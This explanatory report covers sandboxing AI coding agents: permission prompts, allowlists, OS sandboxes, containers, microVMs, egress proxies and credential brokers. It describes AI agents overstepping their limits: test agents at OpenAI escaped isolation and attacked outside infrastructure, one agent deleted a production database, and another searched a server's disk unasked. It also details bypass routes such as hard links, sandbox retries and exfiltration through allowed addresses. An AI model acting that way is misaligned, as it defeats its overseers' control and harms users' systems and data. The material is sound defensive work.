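### How often developers approve

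Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In May it had put the figure at roughly 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the second model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Both the testers and the model missed 110. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

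The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers were three times as careful on their own machines, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

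Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Allowlists

Developers who tire of prompts often write rules that let some commands run without one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores these broad rules so that the second model still reviews the commands.

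An allowlist can also weaken a sandbox. According to Cursor documentation from May 2026, commands on the allowlist run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Developers should therefore keep these rules narrow and check how they affect both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

To reduce approval fatigue, toolmakers let commands run without a prompt inside a sandbox. Cursor built one instead of a very detailed allowlist so that agents would interrupt developers less, according to its staff post *Agent Sandboxing*. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

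That figure measures convenience, but it also matters for security because people probably pay somewhat more attention to the prompts that remain. In Anthropic's experiment, however, testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even before they had seen many prompts. The sandbox helps more by limiting commands that nobody has reviewed.

Approval also fails when an attacker has persuaded the developer. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like ordinary instructions. Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The instruction came from the user, so a check for unrequested actions would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have prevented the leak.

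### Built-in sandboxes

A built-in sandbox runs the agent's commands under limits that the operating system enforces. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, these limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

On macOS, coding agents sandbox commands with Seatbelt, which Apple also uses to sandbox its system applications. The harness supplies a profile of what a command may do, and the kernel enforces it.

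Linux has several mechanisms that agents can combine. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the computer, which can leave out folders, other programs and the network. Seccomp filters a program's requests to the kernel. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to chosen files and some other resources. It began with rules for files, then added network ports and, more recently, signals to other programs and one kind of local socket (Wang and Zheng, *Sandlock*, 2026).

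Wang and Zheng's own sandbox, built on Landlock and seccomp, started a command in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker's rootless mode. The difference matters for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux in December 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). Codex has since moved to bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback.

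Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows has no ready-made equivalent that suits a coding agent. OpenAI rejected AppContainer, Windows' own app sandbox, because it suits programs whose needs are known in advance, whereas an agent may run almost any developer tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual machine, but it would separate the agent from the developer's real project and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. OpenAI also considered running the agent at low integrity, but the project folder would then have needed the same label, which would have opened it to other low-integrity programs.

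OpenAI's first version used a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges. With a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only if both the developer's account and a special sandbox identity have permission. This method needed no administrator rights, but its network limits, which Wiesen calls "advisory", were settings that a program could ignore. OpenAI therefore moved to separate user accounts, and Codex now uses the token by itself only as a fallback.

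### Current defaults

The table shows the defaults in documentation from May to November 2026. The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Wiesen, and the Cursor entries from Cursor's *Run Modes* and the company's older documentation. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. The limits for Claude Code apply once the developer turns on the sandbox.

| Agent | Command sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What commands can read | Network |
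|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and a temporary folder | Almost the whole computer | Each new address needs approval |
| Codex | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Almost the whole computer | Off |
| Cursor | In Auto-review mode, when possible | Project and temporary folders | The whole computer in May; later versions have a setting for this | Off until the developer opens it |
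| Zed | Yes | Project, except its Git data | No limit among the main default rules | Off |

Cursor recommends Auto-review mode to most people, according to *Run Modes* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' copy of Cursor's documentation. The mode runs commands known to be safe, sandboxes others when it can, and sends the rest to a second model.

The products also differ in what they do when they can't sandbox a command. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one. A defender who relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy.

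Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the developer or a second model reviews the retry, or nobody does. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired developer's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. Strict sandbox mode turns off these retries, but commands the developer has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it. Companies can enforce these settings centrally. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandboxed mode.

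### What a command sandbox closes

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox normally hides the developer's other programs from the agent's commands, which protects those programs' memory and environment variables. On Windows, a write-restricted token adds a check only for writing, so it shouldn't by itself stop a command from reading another program's memory. macOS already protects most browsers and password managers from inspection.

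A command's access to the clipboard, the password store and the SSH agent depends mainly on which local services it can contact. Codex blocks local and private network addresses by default.

Browser sessions and cloud logins are often the least protected, because many of their tokens are stored in ordinary files. A rule that prevents a command from changing such a file doesn't stop the command from reading the secret in it.

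### Sandboxes that limit writing but not reading

Agents have broad read access partly because development tools keep libraries and settings all over the disk. Restricting only writes prevents a lot of accidental damage and lets the agent read the files it needs without asking each time, but a compromised agent can still steal credentials it can read.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default read access includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name them. On the example laptop, a sandboxed test command could therefore read a cloud login saved as plain text, even though the test doesn't use the cloud.

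Blocking the network makes it harder to send a secret out, but the harness normally still passes a command's output to the model provider. The agent may also have another tool that can reach the web. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that any setup with outside network access can leak data that the agent can read.

The remedy is to start with no access to the developer's files and add what the task needs. Claude Code can block sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places where users keep files, while leaving the project readable. Codex can limit commands to the project and a minimal set of system files. Either setting may break a tool that relies on its usual configuration, but the developer can allow access to one folder at a time. Credentials inside the project need a separate rule because both settings leave the project readable.

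### Sandboxes that confine commands but not the agent

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Its tools for reading and editing files run inside the harness and follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox rule that stops a shell command from reading a file doesn't stop the agent's file-reading tool. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at certain points) run as separate programs with the developer's full access.

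Codex's permission profiles have a similar limit. They don't cover MCP servers, browser tools, or actions that the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox. For their sandbox, Wang and Zheng likewise assume that the program running the agent can be trusted.

This gap is more serious if the attacker controls the harness and not just text the model reads. If injected text misleads the model, the harness can still refuse the model's request to open a file. But if a developer installs a tampered extension, malicious code could run in the harness itself, where it can ignore the permission rules and act without starting a sandboxed command.

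Running the whole agent inside a sandbox also restricts the parts that a command sandbox doesn't cover. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a beta research preview, applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the entire Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic advises that the command sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work.

The developer still has to choose the runtime's permissions carefully. Claude Code needs to save some of its own data, but if it can also change its settings, those changes may apply the next time it starts without the runtime. Anthropic recommends blocking writes to the settings that Claude Code loads.

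### Files that programs outside the sandbox may trust

Files that an agent writes inside a sandbox may later be trusted by programs outside it.

Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Zed all make selected settings or Git data read-only, even inside the project. In Zed, the agent can ask for other temporary permissions, giving its reason, but not for permission to write to the protected Git data.

These protections can't cover every tool a project might use. OpenAI advises treating changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them and turning off editor features that run code from the project. When an agent has worked unattended in the sandbox runtime, Anthropic recommends reviewing the folders the agent could change. On Linux, Anthropic also recommends checking anything the agent created, because the runtime makes its list of protected files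 at startup.

Review is hard when an agent has changed hundreds of files. It is more dependable to run the project's tests and development tools inside the same boundary as the agent, and to open the project outside that boundary only after review.

### The "Names Are Not Objects" experiment

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested how much these gaps matter and built a design to close them. The title refers to a mistake common to many published attacks on coding agents, in which a check approves a name, such as a file path or the text of a command, but a later step connects that name to something else. The command may then affect an object that nobody approved, even if the check was correct about the name.

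In Commey's threat model, the attacker already controls the model, the harness and any code the agent runs. The attacker can plant files in the project beforehand and knows the full policy, but can't directly control the operating system, the broker or the person who reviews requests. A meaningful limit has to withstand an adaptive attacker, and this one is close to that.

In the Zero-Trust Agent Cells design, the agent process runs in a sandbox that stops it from opening the project's files, using the network or starting programs directly. It has to send each request to a broker, which works out exactly what the request would affect before applying the policy. The broker then checks that it is acting on the object it authorised. Programs that the broker starts run in another sandbox based on the same policy.

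Some requests need a person's approval. The broker shows the reviewer the actual file or action. The approval works only once, for that request and object, and expires after ten minutes.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against five configurations, counting an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's goal. The first configuration had no defence, to confirm that each attack worked, and all 74 succeeded. The second had an allowlist, and the third added a command sandbox modelled on those in current coding agents. The fourth used the broker but left the agent process unconfined, and the fifth was the full design. The table shows how many attacks succeeded against the last four configurations, with those held for review in brackets.

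| Type of attack | Attacks tried | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files for outside tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network access | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| False or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
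| Going around the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| **All types** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12 (13)** | **2 (14)** |

The full design blocked 58 attacks outright. The two that succeeded each disguised a secret and sent it to an address the policy allowed. Commey had excluded this kind of leak from the design's goals but included the two attacks to show the limits of its protection.

The agent process needs confinement as well as a broker. In Commey's broker-only test, the broker handled requests well, but all ten attacks that bypassed it succeeded. None of them succeeded once Commey confined the process.

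Of the 56 successful attacks, 29 were of four types against which that configuration had no defence: files for outside tools, false or repeated requests, misuse of approvals and going around the broker. The three-quarters success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often current command sandboxes fail against real attacks. Still, in the two categories where a command sandbox should help most, file access and running programs, 19 of 36 attacks succeeded.

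Commey also reproduced the mechanisms of ten published incidents, without running the affected products. The allowlist stopped none of them, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. The full design blocked seven and held the other three for review.

An attack held for review is stopped only if the reviewer refuses it. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence. The strongest design in the experiment therefore relies on a person's judgement. Showing the reviewer the real object should make that judgement easier, but Commey didn't study how accurately people review the requests, and Anthropic's experiment is a reason for caution.

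### What the broker costs, and what the experiment leaves out

The full design completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, all of which a simulated reviewer approved. It completed only four of seven longer workflows. The configurations without a broker completed every operation and workflow.

Of the three failed workflows, one set up a separate Python environment and another ran a build that started another program. In the third, the design blocked a shortcut that stages and commits changes in one step, although committing worked if the files were staged first. A developer could therefore use this design to change code and run a simple test, but many real projects have build tools that start other programs.

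Speed was less of a problem. A request that did no work took 4 milliseconds, and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer when the broker started them.

Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, and tested them on one small Python project. The prototype runs only on macOS and hasn't yet run with an ordinary coding agent. The command sandbox in the comparison only approximates commercial ones. While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the prototype, seven of them of the kind it was meant to prevent. All are now fixed, but Commey notes that extending the tests kept revealing new cases.

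The experiment also excludes flaws in the kernel or Seatbelt, and none of its seven categories specifically covers the clipboard, keychain or browser. The experiment is good evidence that confining the whole agent and checking real objects stops many attacks that an allowlist misses, but it can't show how often the design would withstand an attacker who chose new attacks.

### A separate user account

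A developer can also give the agent its own account on the computer, which the kernel isolates from the developer's account. This protects the memory of the developer's programs, the unlocked password store and the browser's saved sessions, as long as the agent's account has neither administrator rights nor control of a privileged container service. It also protects cloud logins if the developer's home folder is private.

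Codex's preferred Windows sandbox uses this approach. During setup, an administrator allows it to create two local accounts, and a firewall rule blocks one of them from outside network access. When the agent's commands ran under the developer's own account, Windows Firewall couldn't apply such a rule to them alone. Codex still uses a write-restricted token, but the token now belongs to one of the new accounts.

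OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read as much as the developer can, so setup gives the new accounts read access to the developer's profile folder. This removes some of the protection a separate account normally provides. Windows still doesn't ordinarily decrypt the developer's protected data for another account, but a cloud token stored in plain text lacks that protection. A developer should add rules that block reads of credentials.

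According to OpenAI's *Windows*, Codex also runs commands on a private desktop by default to isolate them from the developer's windows. The private desktop may not protect the clipboard, because desktops in the same Windows session can share one. If a company's policy prevents the account setup, Codex can fall back to the weaker sandbox under the developer's own account, so developers should check which sandbox they are using.

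On macOS and Linux, a developer would normally create the agent's account by hand and share only the project folder with it. A separate login session is best for the agent, because switching accounts inside the developer's terminal can carry over environment variables or a connection to the display.

A separate account doesn't limit the agent's network access, and a service on a local port may accept requests from any account on the machine. The setup is also somewhat inconvenient, because both accounts need access to the project and the agent may need its own copies of development tools. For a command-line agent, this inconvenience is usually small compared with the benefit of keeping the agent out of the developer's other programs.

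### Containers

The kernel gives a container its own process list and its own view of files and the network. If the developer shares only the project folder with the container, a program inside cannot ordinarily reach the host's clipboard, session bus, password store, browser profile or cloud logins.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex runs in a container by default on a developer's machine. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example dev containers, which package a development environment so that an editor can work inside it. The examples include a firewall that restricts outside connections. The whole agent can run inside the container, which then isolates its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers as well as the commands it runs.

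The developer can undo much of a container's protection by sharing too much with it. Mounting the whole home folder exposes the credentials stored there, and access to the host's container service can give the agent control of the host. Editors may also share logins for convenience, as when the Dev Containers extension for VS Code makes the developer's SSH agent and Git credentials available inside the container. Anyone using a container to limit a compromised agent should turn such features off.

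A container also doesn't protect what's inside it. OpenAI warns that with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could steal anything available in the dev container, including the Codex login. It recommends that setup only for trusted projects. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, reviewed 14 sandboxes for coding agents, from containers to virtual machines. They concluded that isolation protects the host from the sandbox but doesn't protect the sandbox "from itself".

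Running Claude Code's command sandbox inside a container can add another limit, but an ordinary container may prevent the full sandbox from starting. Claude Code offers a weaker mode for this case, which can let commands see the container's other processes. Anthropic advises using this mode only when the container already provides the isolation the developer needs.

Companies can't rely on a shared dev container configuration alone to keep agents confined, because a developer can still start Claude Code directly on the laptop. Anthropic recommends device management or software allowlisting for companies that need to prevent this.

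If the agent worked on the example laptop's failing test in a container with the project, the test tools and a password for a disposable database, it would lose most of the access it doesn't need. On Linux, though, the agent and the browser would still share a kernel. An exploitable flaw in that kernel could let the agent escape a container or a sandbox, or get past the separation between accounts.

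## Virtual machines, network limits and restricted credentials

A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so taking over that kernel doesn't by itself give the agent access to the developer's computer. But the agent may still be able to send data over the network or misuse a credential the developer gave it. Defenders therefore combine virtual machines with egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program can contact, and brokers that hold credentials for the agent.

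### How a microVM differs from a container

A program in a container sends its requests, known as system calls, to the host's kernel. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). Docker's default filter blocks only 40 to 50 of them. A flaw in the code that handles any of the others could let a program escape its container.

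Programs in a microVM make the same system calls, but the microVM's own kernel handles them. The processor keeps the microVM's memory apart from the host's, so a program that takes over the microVM's kernel still can't read the host's memory.

A program on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, gives the microVM a simple simulated disk and network connection. To break out, an agent would normally need to exploit a flaw in this monitor or in the hypervisor, the part of the host's operating system that controls the processor's virtualization features. Both are far smaller than the Linux kernel. Some monitors, such as Amazon's Firecracker, simulate little of the hardware found in an ordinary PC so that there is less code to attack.

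A microVM's kernel has no record of the programs running on the host, so the agent can't list them or read their memory. Like an agent in a carefully configured container, it also has no connection to the host's clipboard, message buses or keychain unless someone sets one up.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a microVM with a private Docker service. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM because Docker relies on the boundary around it, not on permissions within it. The agent can install packages and start test containers without asking anyone or using the host's Docker socket. *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* recommends throwaway virtual machines over containers for this reason.

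The distinction between containers and virtual machines is less sharp on a Mac, where Docker's ordinary containers share a single Linux virtual machine. Apple's newer container framework gives each container its own virtual machine.

### Full virtual machines, second computers and remote workspaces

| Where the agent works | What it shares with the laptop | Main advantage | Common way back to the developer's access |
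|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | Starts quickly and is easy to discard | Shared project folder |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware and hypervisor, with more simulated devices | Can run a complete desktop or a different operating system | Tools that share folders and the clipboard |
| Second computer | Often the local network | No shared hypervisor | The same accounts logged in on both |
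| Remote workspace | The connection from the developer's editor | Keeps the agent's programs off the laptop | Copied or forwarded credentials |

A full virtual machine uses more memory than a microVM and simulates more hardware, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. But a Linux microVM can't run a Mac application, so a developer who wants an agent to test one needs a macOS virtual machine or a second Mac.

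Running the agent on a second computer protects the laptop even if the hypervisor has a flaw. It does little to protect the developer's accounts if the developer logs in to the same ones on both machines. For example, two Apple devices signed in to one account can share a clipboard, and browser synchronisation can copy saved passwords across. The second computer should have its own accounts, and preferably its own section of the network, since services on the laptop or a home storage device may accept connections from any machine on the same network.

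With a remote workspace, the agent works on a server and the developer connects through an editor. *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* describes a developer who used one and concluded that it mostly moved the problem to the server. When the developer asked an agent for a banner image containing a company's logo, the agent searched the server's entire disk for a suitable picture without asking permission. The search did no harm, but on a server holding several projects' secrets, a similar search could expose all of them to an agent working on one project.

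A workspace that a developer has used for a year may contain almost as many credentials as the laptop it was meant to protect. A separate workspace for each project would limit this. NVIDIA also advises managing how long a sandbox lasts so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

### One boundary toward the host, another toward the network

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac. The design assumes the agent is hostile, regardless of the cause, and has full privileges inside the sandbox. It separates two boundaries.

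The boundary between the sandbox and the host, which Prasakis calls the south boundary, protects the Mac's running programs and the files outside the shared folder. The north boundary, between the sandbox and every other machine, protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and other people's computers from the agent.

A microVM only separates the agent from the host. If its network connection is unrestricted, an agent that never escapes can still send out every secret it can read, as *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* points out. Blocking the internet also doesn't protect the laptop if the agent can change a script that the developer will later run there.

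### How convenience reopens the boundary toward the host

SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the agent, which can read, change or destroy anything in it. Prasakis accepts this risk because a coding agent started in the same folder without a sandbox could do the same. Docker Sandboxes also shares the current folder by default. Programs outside the microVM may later run files the agent has changed, so Docker advises treating those changes like a proposal from an untrusted contributor.

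Docker offers a safer arrangement called clone mode. The agent can read the developer's repository but works on a private copy inside the microVM, and its changes reach the laptop only when the developer fetches them. This protects the original files from modification, but the agent can still read passwords in the project folder, including in files the developer has told Git to ignore, so those secrets need to be kept outside that folder.

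Direct sharing has a less obvious weakness. Docker checks access by a file's path, but a file can have two names, called hard links, in different folders. If one is in the project and the other is elsewhere on the laptop, an agent that edits the file in the project also edits it outside. Commey found this mismatch between names and objects in many attacks on coding agents.

SSH agent forwarding is on by default in Docker Sandboxes. If the developer's laptop has a usable SSH agent, any program in the microVM can use the keys it holds but can't copy them. A developer who chose a microVM to keep an AI agent away from their keys may not expect this. Turning forwarding off and uploading finished work from outside the microVM is better.

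Clipboard sharing also differs between products. A program in Docker's microVM can put text on the laptop's clipboard but can't read text already there, and reading images requires a separate setting. The agent therefore can't read a copied password, but it could still replace a copied command, so Docker advises checking the clipboard after running untrusted code. SideKernel shares text in both directions. Prasakis lists no risk for that feature, which seems too lenient because developers often copy passwords.

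SideKernel also makes any network port that opens in the microVM available on the Mac, so the developer can test a web server without extra steps. Prasakis acknowledges that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service to the host. The developer's browser might then open a page controlled by the agent at an address that looks local and safe.

Some parts of an agent may run outside the microVM. Local MCP servers connected through Docker's gateway run on the laptop, with the laptop's permissions, and if one of them starts a container, it uses the host's Docker service. Docker says to treat these servers as trusted. Because they take requests from an agent that may be compromised, a developer should connect as few of them as possible.

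Docker can also share a folder of skills between sandboxes. An agent that can write to this folder could change instructions that another agent later follows in a different microVM. Docker's documentation is inconsistent about whether sandboxes can write to the folder by default, so developers should check the setting.

Developers often copy a token into a virtual machine to get a tool working. Whoever controls the virtual machine can copy the token, and deleting the machine afterwards doesn't cancel the token. SideKernel lets a user save an image of installed packages and settings for later sandboxes. That image could carry a token, or a program that an agent has tampered with, into every new session. It is safest to save the image before an agent has worked in the sandbox.

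### Egress control, step by step

Suppose the agent needs to download a package to run the failing test. In Docker Sandboxes, the microVM's outgoing traffic, including the package installer's, has to pass through a proxy on the laptop. A resolver inside the sandbox first looks up the registry's address and applies the network policy to the lookup. The proxy then decrypts the installer's connection, which it can do because the microVM trusts the proxy's certificates, and checks the destination's name against the policy. According to Docker, if the policy allows the registry, the proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it. Otherwise, the proxy blocks the request.

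An agent could avoid a proxy that handles only web requests by using another kind of traffic. Docker forwards other TCP connections, such as SSH, through the same host proxy and applies the policy to them too. It turns off UDP, another common way of sending data, by default.

This arrangement meets the earlier test for a meaningful limit. The proxy runs outside the microVM, so an agent with administrator rights inside the microVM can't change it. Even an agent that knows the whole list of allowed addresses can't contact any others.

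However, the agent can still send data to any address on the allowlist. Docker's default list includes broad entries, one of which covers many Google services besides the AI models, and Docker suggests removing entries that the developer doesn't need. The allowlist in *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* is fairly typical of what a developer needs, with 14 entries that cover package registries, model providers and all of GitHub. But anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent that is allowed to download from the site may also be able to upload to an attacker's repository. Both attacks that succeeded against Commey's full design went through permitted addresses.

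More precise rules help. Wang and Zheng argue that an agent's network policy should be able to distinguish between types of web request and between parts of a site. A developer could then allow downloads from one repository and block uploads everywhere. But even a download request sends some information to the server, and a proxy can't reliably recognise a secret that the agent has disguised.

SideKernel has a simpler control, a switch that lets the agent contact only Anthropic's model service. This is close to the minimum access an agent needs to use an online model, and it suits projects whose packages are already installed. But SideKernel can't yet allow selected other addresses, so a developer who needs one package has to reopen the whole network temporarily. Turning the restriction off requires the user's approval.

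NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time an action, such as a new network connection, would break the isolation rules. It considers a single approval that covers many later actions inadequate. Asking each time is safer, but developers who already approve nearly every prompt are unlikely to examine dozens more. A short list of rules that rarely needs exceptions will probably work better.

### Credential brokers, step by step

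In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy is also the credential broker. The developer stores a key on the laptop, and the agent sends its request without the key. The proxy identifies the service, adds the key to the request and forwards it. The key never enters the microVM, so a compromised agent can't find it there in a file, an environment variable or another program's memory.

SideKernel does the same with the developer's Claude login, except when the developer first logs in from inside the sandbox. The credentials are then briefly in the sandbox, until SideKernel moves them to the Mac's keychain. Logging in on the Mac first avoids this.

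A broker of this kind limits where the agent can use a key, but not necessarily what the agent does with it. If a broker had held the cloud token in the PocketOS case, the agent couldn't have copied the token. But if the broker's rules had allowed requests to Railway, it would have added the token to the deletion request and sent it on, and the database would still have been deleted.

A stricter broker could accept only certain operations, such as reading a project's logs, but someone would have to write and update rules for each service. A narrow cloud role provides much of the same restriction with less work, because the provider already checks every request.

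Neither approach prevents an agent from misusing an operation it is supposed to perform. An agent allowed to propose code changes can propose a harmful one, and an agent allowed to read customer records for debugging can read more of them than it needs. Only limits on how much the agent can do, or human review of the results, help much in these cases.

The proxy is also a valuable target because it runs on the laptop, decrypts traffic and holds keys. The agent can send it any number of requests, and a flaw in it could both let the agent bypass the network rule and expose the credentials.

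### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A supporting service can weaken the layers of protection around it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and reached the internet through a shared internal service.

The setting described in OpenAI's technical report was very different from a developer's laptop. The agents were working in a research cluster, on tests meant to measure their maximum cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses in its products, including filters for dangerous requests and the second model that reviews an agent's actions. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by more than 99%.

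The incident therefore can't show how often an agent on a laptop would try something similar. It is better evidence of how well the layers of protection work. OpenAI had designed the environment to keep the agents off the internet and had a security team and monitoring in place, and few laptops are as well defended.

OpenAI responded by requiring every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM. At first it also blocked all outgoing network access, and it later removed the shared service from the environment. For riskier work, OpenAI is now adding two separate network controls, one around the sandbox and another around the cluster, designed so that the workload can't change either. It is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact, and regularly using its own models to test the limits.

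OpenAI's main lesson is that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and it recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. Independence matters more than the number of controls. For example, a developer might combine a microVM, a network rule and a credential broker. If the same proxy enforces the network rule and holds the credentials, a single flaw in it can defeat both of those controls. Limits at the cloud provider are more independent because they don't rely on the laptop.

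An alert on a developer's laptop is of little use unless the developer, or someone at the company, is ready to stop the agent. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on June 27, and responders traced it to a test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until July 20. It now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

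### Whether kernel flaws belong in the threat model

People who build and use these sandboxes disagree about whether a coding agent on a laptop needs its own kernel. *Sandboxing OpenCode With Bubblewrap and Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime* calls kernel exploits "well outside the threat model that matters" for coding agents, and adds that anyone seriously worried about them shouldn't run the agent on a workstation. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* strongly favours separate kernels on servers that run strangers' code, but takes a similar view of laptops, where it describes the usual threat as an agent that is mostly helpful and occasionally careless.

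A light sandbox that hides powerful tokens and restricts the network would prevent many of the failures that people report. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed no kernel flaw, because it could already read such a token. Developers may also keep using a light sandbox, whereas a container or virtual machine can require them to reinstall all their tools. Wang and Zheng add that containers and microVMs were designed for running services and can be excessive for a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds.

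The startup delay is a weaker objection when one microVM is used for a whole session, because the developer waits only once. The delay can also be short. Cohen and Fogel give startup times of about 150 milliseconds for a microVM from the provider E2B and about 90 milliseconds for a container from its competitor Daytona.

NVIDIA, by contrast, advises using virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's. Attackers usually need to run their own code on a machine before they can exploit its kernel, and a coding agent they control can already run it for them. Capable models also reduce the skill and time needed for the exploit itself. OpenAI reports that the weaknesses its agents used included a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. Developers who put off restarting their laptops may also be running kernels with published flaws.

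Prasakis agrees that a microVM isolates better than a container, but calls the comparison with Seatbelt an open question that deserves its own study. That caution seems right because Seatbelt can deny a program much of the access a container would give it, even though both rely on the host's kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products on one Linux server with default settings. Three use microVMs and one uses ordinary containers. In the fifth, Google's gVisor, a program between the sandbox and the host's kernel handles most system calls itself. The researchers made 28 checks for information about the host and counted published flaws that could help a program escape.

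| Product | Type | Checks that revealed host information (of 28) | Escape-related flaws published, May 2024 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | 0 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 1 |
| gVisor | Separate program handling system calls | 2 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | 4 |

The results generally favour separating the kernels. The flaw counts understate the difference because they cover only the isolation software, and the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws of all kinds in the same period. Any of these kernel flaws that a program in a container can trigger exposes the host, whereas in a microVM most such flaws would affect only the microVM's own kernel.

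But microVMs can have serious flaws too. Those in the table affect the software behind E2B and Arrakis. They all became public in 2026 and include the first of this kind that Andronchik and Lokhmakov had recorded for either. The zero for microsandbox is not reassuring, because they found no sign that anyone had publicly tested its isolation software in depth.

Updates also mattered. The self-hosted version of E2B had used the same release of its microVM software for 399 days, and Arrakis for at least 471 days. Both lacked a fix for a published escape-related flaw. Daytona's default installation had all the relevant fixes for its container software but turned off several normal container protections, so its results are a poor guide to a carefully configured container.

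The researchers deliberately gave no overall ranking. They also didn't test Seatbelt, Landlock or Docker Sandboxes, so a Mac user can't make the choice from this study alone.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different adversaries in mind. A separate kernel adds little to a well-configured container if the agent is confused or following a fixed instruction. An adaptive, hostile agent could exploit a kernel flaw, so a defence against that agent should account for such flaws. In both cases, developers should first remove credentials and restrict the network, because an agent has no reason to attack the kernel while a readable token gives it what it wants. A microVM is then worth adding, even for someone who doubts that kernel attacks are likely, because it can provide a private container service.

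### Why many developers don't use one

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the true rate of sandbox use to be lower. The figure may also miss some protection, because seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said the one built into their agent was sufficient. The survey therefore seems to have measured mainly the use of separate tools.

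The current users, who could choose several answers, most often named Docker Sandboxes (12 people) and full virtual machines (nine). Only two used a second computer.

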